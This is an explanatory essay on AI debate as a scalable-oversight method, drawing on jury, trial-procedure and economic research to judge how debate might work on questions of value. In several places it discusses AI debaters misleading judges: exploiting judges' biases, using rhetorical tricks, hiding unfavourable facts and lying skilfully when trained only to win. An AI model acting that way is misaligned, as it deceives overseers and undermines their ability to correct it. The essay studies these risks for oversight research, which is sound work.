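# Courts, competitive debate and deliberative polls as evidence about AI debate on questions of value

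## AI debate, questions of value, and what human institutions can show

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a debate judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Training then rewards the winner's behaviour. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can keep correcting AI systems whose work they can no longer check directly.

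Researchers have tested AI debate mostly on questions with known answers, but many of the most important decisions have no answer key. Deciding whether a prison sentence is fair, or whether a country should change its abortion law, requires a normative judgment, which is a judgment about what is right, fair, deserved or worth doing rather than about facts. Societies already use structured argument to settle such questions. In court, opposing sides argue before a judge or jury, and competitive debaters argue before judges who name a winner. In deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, ordinary people chosen at random hear competing experts, discuss the issue, and then answer a survey or vote. Social scientists have studied these institutions for decades, and their findings are some of the closest evidence available on how AI debate might fare on questions of value.

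### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the method as a game:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The rules allow them to give the same one, but the interesting case is the one where they differ.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
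5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each system better at winning.

The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to pick whichever side said "the most useful true thing". After training, the system can answer a user's question without holding a debate. It gives the kind of answer it learned to give in step 2, when an opponent would attack its answers.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge can decide without considering every other destination, or even most of the arguments about these two. A debate follows a single line through an enormous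 tree of possible arguments, and if both sides are skilled, that line should contain the arguments that decide the question.

A result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, supports the intuition. If the human judge is replaced with a program *H* that can only make quick checks, *H* can answer only easy questions on its own. If an AI system can offer *H* a proposed solution *x* to a question *q*, the two together can settle any question of the form "is there an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true?" If an opponent can then reply with *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* that no *y* can defeat. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough alternating turns, perfect players could lead a suitable *H* to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit. The proof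 assumes that the judge, though limited, never errs on the small step at the end. On a question of value, that step may be what people disagree about.

AI debate then depends on one hypothesis, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who lies gives the opponent a chance to win by exposing the lie. If the hypothesis holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and two well-trained systems should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

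The early evidence was slight. In one test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them, it picked the right side 88.9% of the time. In informal games between people about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could accept these results and still doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to give it up, and they asked for experiments on that problem.

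Debate poses a further difficulty even when the honest side wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, debaters can still choose how to frame the evidence and what else to convey. This freedom matters more when they disagree about how much weight each true fact deserves.

### Why the judge matters, and why tests need known answers

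A year after the original proposal, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) focused on the judge rather than the debaters. It described debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on how judges respond to their own biases. If a judge will set aside a bias once someone points it out, debaters can win by pointing it out, so both the debates and the verdicts improve. If a judge likes having a bias confirmed, debaters are rewarded for confirming it and training makes them expert at doing so. That judge might do worse with debate than without it.

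If that is right, debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and they did not know whether most people are above the threshold. The transition from failure to success could span a wide range of ability, and the threshold could vary by question, so the same person might judge a dispute about chemistry well and a dispute about punishment badly.

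*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats consistent human error as a weak point of debate. It sketches a version of debate that would tolerate a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions, even if nobody knows which ones. A reader asked how anyone could measure that share where there are no true answers to compare against. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, but this helps only if one already trusts those teams.

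Irving and Askell proposed experiments without AI to test how well people judge debates. AI systems in 2019 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language, so two people would debate instead, for instance two experts arguing before a layperson, with one of them told to lie. The experimenters would see whether honesty was the winning strategy. Irving and Askell listed several conditions for a good test question. The first was that the experimenters must know the true answer. In addition, the false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts.

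In one of their own informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them sided with the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. The organisers could tell that the verdict was wrong only because they knew the answer; otherwise the debate would have looked like a success. They traced the error to the misunderstanding and let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

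Irving and colleagues offer "Should we interview Eve?" as a subject for debate. The debaters have her résumé and links to her past work. Some of what they argue about is factual, such as whether she can do the job and whether she ran the project she lists, and an experimenter can check those points. But suppose everyone agrees that Eve is capable, and that she has less experience than other applicants because she spent three years caring for a parent. No record settles whether the employer should make allowance for those years, and two thoughtful employers with the same information may disagree. If the judge decides in Eve's favour, the experimenter cannot mark the verdict right or wrong. The design fails even before the debate begins, because nobody can say which debater should be told to lie.

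Irving and Askell noted that values are intertwined with facts, and that success gets harder to measure as questions become more value-laden. They thought a right answer could exist in principle: the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases, an idea philosophers discuss as reflective equilibrium. But nobody can look that answer up, and they expected some disagreements to remain even under those conditions. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that builds on their paper, lists "moral blind spots" among the errors of human judges, yet assumes that every AI output has a true quality which someone could in theory know. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, where they say it is unclear whether debate or related methods would work for research tasks that lack clear criteria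 for success.

### Yardsticks in place of truth

People can sometimes tell that a judgment is mistaken without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving each a White-sounding or an African American-sounding name. The name alone changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that an employer who lets the name decide has made a mistake, whoever deserved the interview.

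Researchers who study courts, debates and assemblies rely on such measures as proxies for better normative judgment, but a bad process can score well on any of them.

The most familiar measure is **agreement with experts**, such as how often a jury reaches the verdict the trial judge would have reached. But a jury that shares the expert's prejudices will score very well. Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, makes the comparison more informative by treating the judge as a second opinion rather than the gold standard. If judge and jury are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. Two raters who were each wrong 90% of the time would also agree in 82%, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Correlated errors make the problem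 worse, and there is reason to expect them in court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists experiments in which both jurors and professional judges showed framing effects, hindsight bias and anchoring, which is the tendency to be swayed by the first number they heard.

The résumé experiment measures **resistance to irrelevant influences**. Researchers vary something that shouldn't matter, such as a name, the order of the speeches or an arbitrary number, and check whether the verdict changes. Passing this test doesn't show good judgment, since an employer who rejects everyone would also pass. The test also requires prior agreement on what is irrelevant, which is a value judgment, though often an easy one.

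To measure **consistency between panels**, researchers give the same case to several juries or judges, or compare judges who receive their cases at random. *Man and machine* reports extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases despite random assignment. It is hard to defend a system in which permission to stay depends on which judge a person happens to get. But panels that share a prejudice will also agree with one another.

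Studies of public deliberation often test for **informed and stable opinions**, meaning that people know more after taking part and their views then hold up over time or under further argument. Of all the yardsticks, this is the closest to reflective equilibrium. Its weakness is that one-sided briefing materials can teach people many true facts and still leave them with a settled opinion that the omitted facts would have overturned.

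**Coherent preferences** are rankings that are consistent with one another. For example, someone who puts hospitals above schools and schools above roads should also put hospitals above roads. Coherent preferences can still be bad, as when a fanatic ranks everything by a single bad principle.

The last yardstick, **acceptance by losers**, is whether the people a decision goes against regard the process as fair and abide by the result. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, summarise earlier research as showing that people think a process is fairer, and react to it better, when it gives them a say. Officials could therefore earn acceptance by listening politely, even if they then ignore everything they heard. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword".

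For most of these tests, a failure is more informative than a pass. If two juries reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong, unless the case has no single right answer. If they agree, both may still be wrong. Doing well on several tests with different weaknesses is better evidence for a process than doing well on one. For example, tossing a coin would pass the résumé test but fail a comparison between panels. Judges who all share a prejudice would pass that comparison because they would agree with one another, but they would fail the résumé test.

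### Changed judgments, better judgments, and AI debaters

People who cite courts or deliberative polls in support of AI debate often fail to distinguish three claims that rest on different kinds of evidence: that argument changes judgments, that it improves them, and that the improvement would carry over to debates between AI systems.

Surveying people before and after a debate can show that argument changes their judgments, but not that it improves them. The questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) were factual, so the researchers could report that human judges became more accurate. They warn that a shift of opinion on a subjective question would not necessarily mean better judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical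 tricks drew human verdicts toward whichever side used them, right or wrong, which shows that judgments can change without improving. When a question has no known correct answer, a claim of improvement has to rest on one of the yardsticks, and it is open to the same objections as that yardstick.

An improvement seen in human settings might not carry over to AI debaters. Irving and colleagues thought human debates were a useful analogy, especially legal arguments, because experts in court explain difficult matters to judges and jurors who know nothing about the field. Irving and Askell nonetheless described the step from human debaters to future AI systems as "a hard ask". Honesty may win in human debates because people lie badly, from lack of practice or from distaste, and that reason would not hold for a system trained only to win. AI debate depends on how the judge performs when both debaters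 are as good as they can be, and few human contests come close to that.

Failures with human advocates are stronger evidence about AI debate than successes are. Irving and Askell expected alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, to become harder as the systems become more capable. On that view, if judges go astray with ordinary human advocates, there is little reason to expect them to do better with stronger debaters. But stronger debaters might still mislead judges who do well with human advocates.

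## Experiments on adversary and inquisitorial trials

Most English-speaking countries try cases by adversary procedure, in which each party gathers and presents its own case to a passive decision-maker. Under inquisitorial procedure, usually associated with continental Europe, the court or its agent directs how evidence is gathered and presented. AI debate copies the adversary arrangement, so evidence that two opposed advocates help a decision-maker more than one neutral investigator does would support it. Psychologists and economists have looked for such evidence since the early 1970s.

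### Resisting an expectation of guilt

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known of these experiments at the University of North Carolina, several of them with Allan Lind, then a graduate student. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), the three tested whether adversary presentation helps a decision-maker resist a prejudgment. College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight and had to decide whether a man who was attacked had fought back with more force than the law of self-defence allows. The experimenters wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it was not.

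Before the trial, the experimenters led half of the judges to expect guilt by reading them a series of cases in which the same sort of act had mostly been unlawful (Diamond and Zeisel 1977, a *Book Review* of the volume that later collected the experiments). Every judge then heard the same fifty statements. In the adversary version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the twenty-five statements that helped their side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read all fifty, still sorted into the same two groups.

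The number of presenters made no significant difference among judges with no implanted expectation, but significantly more of those who expected guilt convicted when one person read everything instead of two. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, reports that the gap was widest partway through, when the judges who expected guilt had heard only the incriminating half. Damaska does not give the size of the difference, so the finding is best read as showing that two presenters weakened the expectation's influence, not that they removed it.

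Diamond and Zeisel suggest a reason. A judge expects damaging facts from someone labelled "prosecution" to be one-sided and discounts them. When an apparently neutral presenter gives the same facts, they seem balanced, and the judge is less wary of them.

### Who searches hardest for facts

Defenders of adversary procedure had also argued that partisan lawyers dig up more facts than neutral ones because they want their client to win. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, who investigated a similar fight by buying facts from the experimenters. Each student had five chances to buy and could take as many facts as they liked, paying in points that they believed would affect their earnings. Each extra fact cost more than the last, much as obscure witnesses take a lawyer more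 effort to find than obvious ones.

Half of the students represented a client and believed they would earn more if the client won. The others worked for the court, had no stake in the result, and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters told each student whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral, and fixed the share of facts that helped the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

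Partisan lawyers searched significantly harder than neutral ones only when the facts ran against them. A lawyer who is losing has to keep looking, while one whose early findings look good can stop. When the facts were balanced or favourable, partisans bought about as many facts as neutral lawyers did. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought 24.5 facts on average against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against a partisan one, while neutral lawyers in the corresponding positions bought 19.0 and 21.5.

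The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues matched students into pairs to work out what a judge would have received in each kind of trial.

| Lawyers in the trial | Judge's picture when the facts split 50–50 | Judge's picture when the facts split 25–75 |
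|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | about 50–50 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral (partisan's share first) | about 60–40 | about 33–67 |

The average purchases roughly explain the 36–64 figure. When two partisans met and the facts split 25–75, the lawyer with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful. The lawyer with the strong case bought only 17, about 13 of them helpful. If both present only what helps them, the judge hears 7 facts for one side and 13 for the other, a split of 35–65. The case looks closer than it is both because the weaker side buys more facts and because the stronger side stops early.

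The judge would not have learned more facts in total, since every kind of pair presented about 18 to 20 different ones. But Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the changed mix. The first facts found may be unrepresentative by chance, which they called "sampling error". Two partisan lawyers would reduce the error that two neutral lawyers would pass on to the judge. Lind and colleagues also acknowledged a drawback. If the facts really favour one party three to one, a judge who hears partisan lawyers never sees the full strength of that party's case. This drawback matters for AI debate, where one system may be defending a plainly wrong answer.

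When a partisan lawyer faced a neutral one, the facts the judge heard favoured the partisan's client more than the full set of facts did, whichever side the full set favoured. When 75% of all the facts favoured that client, 88% of those the judge heard did. A debate between an AI system that argued to win and one that reported candidly would have the same structure.

These figures come from five to ten pairs per condition. The experiment also measured what would reach a judge rather than any verdict, and a judge who knew that partisans hide things might allow for that. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that real lawyers behave like the students, who had only one case each. An overworked public defender with a weak case might settle it and put the effort into a stronger one.

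### Whether the inquisitorial condition resembled a real court

Damaska's main objection was that the 1972 experiment contained no inquisitorial trial. In the continental trials Damaska describes, the judge reads a file on the case before the trial. The judge asks each witness to tell the story freely and then questions the witness. The parties may add questions only after that. In the experiment, the judges listened passively in both versions. They heard facts already sorted into those for and against the defendant, and they never had to ask whether a statement was true. Damaska thought this looked more like closing speeches than the taking of evidence. Damaska restated the finding as showing that, in close cases, a summing-up by two people counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a summing-up by one.

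An active judge might not have done better. Damaska points out that a judge who has read the file forms theories early and may listen more readily to testimony that fits them. Passive judges can suspend judgment for longer, but they hear witnesses whom lawyers have coached, and cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful. To compare the procedures fairly, Damaska proposed filming a staged crime, having witnesses watch the film, and checking each judge's findings against it. The correct findings would then be known, unlike in the tavern case.

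Diamond and Zeisel objected that the experimenters had exaggerated the contrast. European courts also have opposing lawyers, who propose most of the evidence. The main difference is who asks most of the questions. They called some of the inquisitorial conditions "parodies of the real world", and thought the best procedure might lie between the extremes. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) similarly argue, in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, that an inquisitorial method of gathering facts and evidence does not explain the difference between continental and American civil procedure.

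The experimenters had already conceded some of this. Lind and colleagues described their conditions as pure types and warned that the results apply to a real system only to the extent that it resembles one of them. According to Damaska, the 1972 team also knew that a true inquisitor is active, but believed their version moved considerably in that direction. This is a weak reply to Damaska, who considers the active judge the essential feature of the procedure.

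Such caution is also hard to reconcile with the conclusions Thibaut and Walker eventually drew. According to Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, they claimed that adversary procedure is better both at establishing facts and at combating bias. The 1972 experiment gives some support to the claim about bias. Their own evidence counts against the claim about facts, since partisan lawyers brought the judge no more facts than neutral lawyers did and distorted the balance when the case was lopsided.

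The realism objection matters much less for AI debate, though. The usual alternative to a debate is a single AI adviser who presents the considerations on both sides while a person listens. The 1972 experiment compared something close to that with two opposed speakers, holding the facts constant, so it is better evidence about AI debate than about French or German courts.

### When one party knows what the other is hiding

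In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) later tested how well each procedure reveals a hidden fact. Inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party had the decisive information, but adversary procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated, meaning that what one party knew bore on what the other was hiding.

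Suppose a used car's engine fails a week after the sale, and the buyer sues. A mechanic had warned the seller about the engine before the sale, but the buyer doesn't know that anyone inspected the car. In an adversary trial, the seller doesn't mention the inspection, and the buyer doesn't know to ask about it. An inquisitorial judge who routinely questions everyone about the car's history is more likely to discover the inspection.

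Now suppose the buyer has found the mechanic's receipt in the glove compartment. The buyer can ask the seller who inspected the car, when, and what they said. A judge running the inquiry without that clue may never ask about the inspection, so the buyer is now the better investigator.

Irving and colleagues hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell, but this seems to require a situation like the one with the receipt. Two AI debaters trained in the same way would know much the same things, which is encouraging. But the advantage would shrink if one had done the research and the other saw only its conclusions.

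### Why advocates might help

Economists have made the same comparison using mathematical models. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives an argument about incentives. Suppose a ministry hires one investigator to look for reasons for and against a new road, and can reward the investigator only according to the final decision. If the investigator finds strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out and the ministry leaves things as they are, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found a strong reason for the road therefore has little to gain by searching for one against it. If the ministry instead hires two advocates and rewards each when their own side prevails, each has an incentive to search for reasons on that side.

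The argument assumes that the ministry can't reward effort directly and that the investigator doesn't care about getting the answer right. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, the neutral students had no stake in the verdict and paid for every fact, yet they searched about as hard as the partisans except in the weak cases.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) showed the stronger result that letting the two parties make their cases is strictly better than having an arbitrator investigate alone, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof, which means deciding in advance who loses if nobody proves anything.

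Suppose, as a simplified example, that each party is equally likely to be in the right, and that parties can hide evidence but not fake it. A plaintiff who is right has an 80% chance of being able to prove it, while a defendant who is right has only a 40% chance. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two, and tosses a coin otherwise, so the arbitrator is right in 80% of cases.

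Under adversary procedure, whoever has favourable proof shows it. If both parties are silent, the arbitrator should rule against the plaintiff, who would probably have had proof if the claim were good. Every deserving defendant and 80% of deserving plaintiffs then win, so the arbitrator is right in 90% of cases. If the arbitrator ruled against the defendant when both were silent, the figure would fall to 70%, which is worse than investigating alone. If the two parties were equally likely to hold proof, adversary procedure would have no advantage in this example, because neither party's silence would be stronger evidence than the other's.

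The advantage over investigating alone therefore depends on how the arbitrator interprets the parties' silence. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that people did not interpret it as Shin's model requires. In laboratory disputes where the decisive facts were never revealed, decision-makers in adversary proceedings were more likely than those in inquisitorial ones to split the money equally. In the example above, an arbitrator who tossed a coin whenever both parties were silent would be right 80% of the time, no more often than one who investigated alone.

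Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (2026) extends Shin's approach and shows that the rules for answering an attack also matter. In its model, an opponent can question a party to suggest that it withheld evidence, which sometimes makes an honest party look deceitful. If that party has no chance to correct the impression, cross-examination makes decisions worse overall. It does not reduce errors on the evidence already gathered, and it discourages parties from gathering more, because good evidence is less likely to win. Letting the party's own lawyer ask follow-up questions reduces errors on the evidence gathered, though some of the discouragement remains. A debate format that ended on an unanswered attack could make decisions worse in the same way.

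### Competing interpretations of the same evidence

In Shin's model, the parties compete by showing or hiding evidence. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz's *Adversarial Decision Making* (*Journal of Law and Economics* 59, 2016), all the evidence is already known, and the parties compete over what it means. Each proposes an interpretation, and the court picks the one that seems more likely to have produced the evidence.

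If the court can always tell which interpretation is more likely, any party that exaggerates loses to an opponent who exaggerates slightly less. Both parties therefore end up proposing the best interpretation, the one a neutral expert would have given. If the court sometimes errs, parties have a reason to exaggerate, because a bolder claim is less likely to win but gains them more if it does.

Froeb and colleagues express the plaintiff's chance of winning as *P*ᵏ / (*P*ᵏ + *D*ᵏ), where *P* and *D* are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and defendant's interpretations given the evidence, and *k* measures how well the court can tell them apart. When *k* = 0, each side has an even chance of winning. As *k* grows, the court comes closer to always choosing the more likely interpretation.

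In their worked example, *k* is 1 and the dispute is over a level of damages between 0 and 1. The evidence consists of two observations, 0.2 and 0.5, and the best interpretation puts damages at 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, which makes the average award 0.362, slightly too high. The plaintiff exaggerates more than the defendant because the evidence sits near the low end of the scale, so there is more room to exaggerate upwards and doing so does less harm to the plaintiff's credibility. The plaintiff also proposes an interpretation under which the observations could have fallen almost anywhere, in effect arguing that the evidence doesn't prove much.

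The average bias here is only 0.013. The spread of outcomes is more worrying, because the court adopts one of the two claims and neither is close to 0.349. In this model, the bias fades as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or receives more evidence.

This result differs from Shin's because it rests on a different assumption about what the parties control. Shin assumes that they hold private evidence, which they can conceal but not falsify, and that the arbitrator draws the right conclusion from silence. Advocates are useful in his model because they bring out evidence the arbitrator would otherwise miss. Froeb and colleagues assume that everyone already has the evidence, so advocates can only add an interpretation, and a fallible court has to choose between two slanted ones. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, let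 the parties differ in what they find as well. They modelled an adversary court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence and a neutral one that averages a sample, and found that neither was always better.

### From disputed facts to disputed values

Most of this research concerns getting facts to a decision-maker, but the judges in the tavern case already had the facts and had to make something closer to a normative judgment. They had to decide whether the defendant had used more force than necessary, either in the defendant's own view or in that of a reasonable person. Damaska regarded the reasonable-person standard as normative. He criticised the experiment for testing legal evaluation when it was supposed to test fact-finding, but that flaw makes the result more relevant to questions of value.

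Adversary presentation did well at resisting irrelevant influences, but it is less clear that the judges' expectation of guilt was irrelevant. Courts want each defendant judged on the evidence in the case, but someone who has just heard that most similar acts were unlawful may have learned something about what the law prohibits. Damaska noted that the judges who followed their expectation might even have been correct. Resisting an expectation of guilt should reduce wrongful convictions but could also increase wrongful acquittals, and the experiment could not count either because it had no correct verdict for comparison.

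Damaska also suggested that argument between opposing sides may suit disputes in which fact and value are intertwined and the truth looks different from different viewpoints, while an investigation by the court suits disputes governed by precise rules. None of the experiments tested this suggestion.

The choice about Eve, the job applicant who spent three years caring for a parent, involves both kinds of dispute. If a former colleague knows that she did not really run the project on her résumé, an opponent with a reason to find that out could be valuable, as in Shin's model. Once everyone accepts the facts, the two sides can still argue about how much allowance to make for the missing years, and the employer may not be able to tell which interpretation is better. Froeb and colleagues' remedy of more evidence works in their model because the evidence points to a true level of damages, but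 learning more about Eve's three years at home might leave the employer just as unsure how much they should count.

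## How often trial judges and juries agree

Real trials, like the experiments on procedure, usually have no record of the correct verdict, but researchers can ask a second person who heard the same evidence what verdict they would have given. The legal scholar Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel did this in *The American Jury* (1966), the first large systematic study of juries. They sent questionnaires to trial judges across the United States, and 555 judges reported on 3,576 criminal trials held in 1954, 1955 and 1958. For each trial, the judge reported the jury's verdict and the verdict he or she would have given without a jury.

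Comparing judges with juries is useful for thinking about AI debate because an expert and a group of non-experts watch the same two advocates argue. If they usually agree, the non-experts may be getting about as much from the arguments as the expert does.

### The agreement rate

Trial judges and juries agreed in 78% of Kalven and Zeisel's cases. In 19%, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted. The reverse happened in 3%.

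These figures depend on how one counts hung juries, which fail to reach a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel treated half of them as convictions and half as acquittals, because an experienced prosecutor told them that about half of the defendants whose juries hung were eventually convicted. Counting every hung jury as a disagreement lowers the agreement rate to 75%.

In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) partly repeated the study with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. This sample was much smaller, and the organisers had included two of the courts because of concerns about hung juries. But the questionnaires were better. Trial judges recorded their own verdicts before hearing the jury's, and the jurors answered questions too.

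| Treatment of hung juries | Agreement in the 1950s | Agreement in 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between conviction and acquittal | 78% | 75% |
| Counted as disagreements | 75% | 70% |
| Left out | 80% | 77% |

When hung juries are divided evenly between convictions and acquittals, juries in the newer trials were again more likely than judges to favour acquittal. Only the jury did so in 19% of trials, and only the judge in 6%. The encyclopedia article *Jury* reports that Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod found similar results in another set of criminal trials. Judge and jury agreed in 74% of those trials, only the jury favoured acquittal in 23%, and only the judge did in 3%.

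Agreement in three-quarters of trials is less impressive than it sounds, because judges and juries both convict most defendants and would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. Spencer calculates that chance alone would produce 62% agreement in both datasets. Agreement also varied widely between cities. Eisenberg and colleagues found that it was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Those courts may have tried different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show that juries in some cities are worse.

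### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a judge and jury hear 100 trials, each with one correct verdict, and disagree in 25. In each disagreement exactly one of them is wrong, so at least 25 of their 200 verdicts are mistaken and their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. Either could be more accurate than this only if the other were less accurate. If the judge were always right, for example, the jury would be right 75% of the time.

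The average accuracy of judge and jury reaches 87.5% only if they are never both wrong in the same trial. It falls by one percentage point for every 1% of trials in which both are wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many such trials there are.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that judge and jury are equally accurate and make their errors independently. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

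*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.75

If both are usually right, *p* ≈ 0.85, and both are wrong in about 2% of trials.

Assuming that judge and jury err independently tends to overstate their accuracy, because a confident but mistaken eyewitness can mislead both. If they agreed in 75% of trials and were both wrong in 10%, their average accuracy would be 77.5%.

Spencer leaves out hung juries and so gets slightly higher agreement rates, with estimated jury accuracy of 87% for the newer trials and 89% for the older ones. These estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because Spencer assumes that judges and juries err independently and that juries are as accurate as trial judges, who have more experience and sometimes know more about the defendant. If judges were ten percentage points more accurate than juries, the jury estimates would fall to 82% and 84%.

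South Korea is an extreme case of verdicts that are not independent, because its juries, introduced in 2008, only advise the trial judge. Kim, Park and colleagues (2013), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found that judge and jury agreed in 91.4% of trials during the first three years. Only the jury favoured acquittal in 7.4% of trials, and only the jury favoured conviction in 1.2%. With 91.4% agreement, the equation above would imply that judge and jury are each right more than 95% of the time.

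Korean judges and juries influence one another. According to the Supreme Court of Korea (2024), jurors who can't reach a unanimous verdict must consider the judge's assessment of the evidence before trying again. The judge then decides the case knowing what the jury recommended, and must explain any departure from it, as The Blue Roof's *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders* notes. Shin Jong-cheol (신종철), reporting for the news site LawFact, gives an average agreement rate of 93.1% over the system's first nine years. In the city of Cheongju, judge and jury agreed in all 66 trials. They may have been right every time, but one may also have deferred to the other.

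Spencer also estimated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, using judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence in the newer study. In one of the two preferred models, about 28 of every 100 defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted about 7 of those 28, and acquitted about 10 of the 72 who were guilty. Trial judges would have convicted about 10 of the 28 and acquitted only 1 of the 72.

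On these figures, trial judges make fewer mistakes overall than juries but convict more innocent people. Juries do better if convicting an innocent person is more than roughly three times as bad as freeing a guilty one. So even a complete count of errors would not show whether judges or juries decide better without a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is. The estimates are rough, because the sample is small and the model estimates the "true" verdicts from patterns in the ratings and decisions.

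### Why juries acquit more often

Confusion among jurors doesn't seem to explain their lean towards acquittal. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges and juries agreed in 78% of the cases that judges called legally simple and 72% of those they called legally complex, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The strength of the evidence mattered more. When trial judges rated it as middling, juries acquitted against the judge's view in 35 trials and convicted against it in 10. When judges rated the case for conviction as strong, the figures were 15 and 1. In the few cases that judges rated as weak, the pattern reversed, and the figures were 0 and 5. That reversal disappears if weak cases are identified by the jurors' ratings instead. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries generally need stronger evidence to convict than judges do.

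Civil cases fit this explanation, because they don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt and the lean disappears in them. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that Kalven and Zeisel found judges and juries agreed on who should win in 79% of personal injury trials, and that juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the person suing.

But when researchers asked trial judges and jurors to express "reasonable doubt" as a number, the judges said that a conviction required an 89% probability of guilt, and the jurors said 79%. Eisenberg and colleagues cite this survey, which had only 25 jurors, as one of several experimental results that suggest jurors require less evidence than judges. If jurors demand more evidence in real trials, the reason may not be that they define the standard more strictly.

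### The liberation hypothesis

Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors' values partly explained why juries disagreed with judges. They relied on the trial judges' explanations of each disagreement. *Jury* attributes 34% of disagreements to differences over the facts alone, 21% to values alone, and 45% to a mixture of the two. Values therefore played some part in about two-thirds of disagreements, but they were the only cause of disagreement in roughly one in twenty of all trials.

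Farrell and Givelber (2010) report a second breakdown in *Liberation Reconsidered*, in which Kalven and Zeisel weighted the reasons why judges and juries disagreed. Evidence then accounted for 54% of disagreement, and sentiments about the law or the defendant for 40%. The remaining 6% came from facts that only the judge knew and from one side having a better lawyer.

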